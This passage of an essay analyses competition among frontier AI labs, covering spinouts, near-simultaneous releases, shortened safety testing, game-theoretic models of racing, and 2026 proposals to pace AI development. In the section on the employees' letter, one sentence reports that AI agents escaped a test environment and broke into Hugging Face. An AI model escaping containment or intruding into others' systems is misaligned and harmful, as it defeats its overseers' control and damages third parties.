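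Anthropic has since become much less reluctant to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in these practices. This is a plausible way for competition to improve safety, but Amodei is judging his own company.

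### The merger that would have reversed the split

Armstrong and his colleagues suggest that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly considered merging after Altman's firing in November 2023. News reports at the time said that OpenAI's directors had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the companies, and that he had declined. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call between the directors and Anthropic's leaders, and said the idea failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

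A merger would have nominally removed one frontier competitor, but it might have created a new one inside Microsoft. OpenAI's staff were already threatening to follow Altman there, and they would have had even more reason to leave if the board had put a rival in charge. Reducing the number of labs is therefore harder in practice than in a model.

### Releases days apart

The leading labs now often release models at nearly the same time. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models within two weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing coding models on the same day. However, companies may time their announcements to take attention away from a rival without doing any less testing, since they can hold a finished model for a few days.

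Reports about safety testing are better evidence. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine OpenAI's models now had days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, but the testers told the newspaper that the work had become less thorough.

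Often the competitors in these episodes were not spinouts. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. In December 2025 he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI has also resisted this pressure at times, for example by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

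### Would the race have happened anyway?

Departures could slow AI development by dividing researchers and chips among more companies. Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. On that assumption, if a lab split into two halves that shared nothing, each would work at about 71% of the original speed. The leading edge of AI would then advance more slowly unless the halves responded to each other by spending more on research.

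Spinouts have also brought in new resources. Anthropic has raised more than $250 billion, counting its stock-market listing, and OpenAI probably would not have raised all of that on top of its own funding. Some of the newest labs have more plausibly slowed the race, because researchers who left Google or Meta to work on world models or robotic laboratories are no longer improving the language models that the leading companies compete over.

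A single dominant lab would have less reason to hurry, but it could also do more harm with its power. Its leaders might underestimate the danger, whereas in all these models companies know roughly how dangerous their AI is and want to avoid a disaster. Employees who disagreed with the leaders would have nowhere else to do the same work. A rival with different views would be valuable if the leaders were wrong, so Anthropic's founding could have been a reasonable decision even if it made OpenAI move faster.

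Google, Meta and the Chinese labs would have competed even without Anthropic, so the departures probably only raised the number of developers at the very top from two to three. In Gan's illustration, adding a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so one extra competitor can matter in theory. But the real effect is probably smaller, because several labs just below the top also put pressure on the leaders.

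### Whether more labs make restraint harder to agree

If each lab had to check on every other, an agreement to slow down would quickly become unmanageable as the number of labs grew, because three labs form 3 pairs and ten form 45. A shared inspector would make this much easier, because ten labs would need only ten inspections. Small labs could also stay outside an agreement until they came close to the frontier.

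Each lab's incentives are a harder problem. In the Chicago researchers' model, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too. Gan finds that one lab's example becomes less effective as the number of labs grows. When labs are almost evenly matched and one slows slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with ten, more than 80 times.

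Employees of the leading labs made a similar argument in public on 28 July 2026. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once and let outsiders check whether a slowdown is happening.

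People whom the departures had separated signed the letter, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Thinking Machines' John Schulman. Sutskever was among the 1,324 people who had signed a few days later (Willison, 2026). An early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* included 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, but xAI was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. Altman supported the letter and said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

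### Amodei's proposals and their critics

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slower pace now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help, partly because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop products. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for safety research.

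Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all supported the general idea within nine hours. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that slowing down would let China catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, saying that otherwise the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. Amodei accepted part of the argument about China, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese labs.

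Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic should not decide the speed of the race, because it was winning and preparing to sell shares. Some lawmakers wanted stricter measures, including a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

As Gan points out, the voluntary White House accord of late September sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much from hurrying. To address this gap, Amodei's November essay proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one, along with government power to block training or releases, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before each new step. Sacks again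 called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large labs can afford fixed compliance costs more easily than small ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The models can't show whether these calls are sincere, because a company would want rules that bind its rivals whether it feared a catastrophe or wanted to keep new competitors out. Voluntary restraint is better evidence because the company gives something up. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. That delay matters in a close race, but it is short compared with the year or two he hopes to gain. In Gan's illustration, a common rule that delayed all three labs by twelve months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while one lab acting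 alone would reduce it much less.
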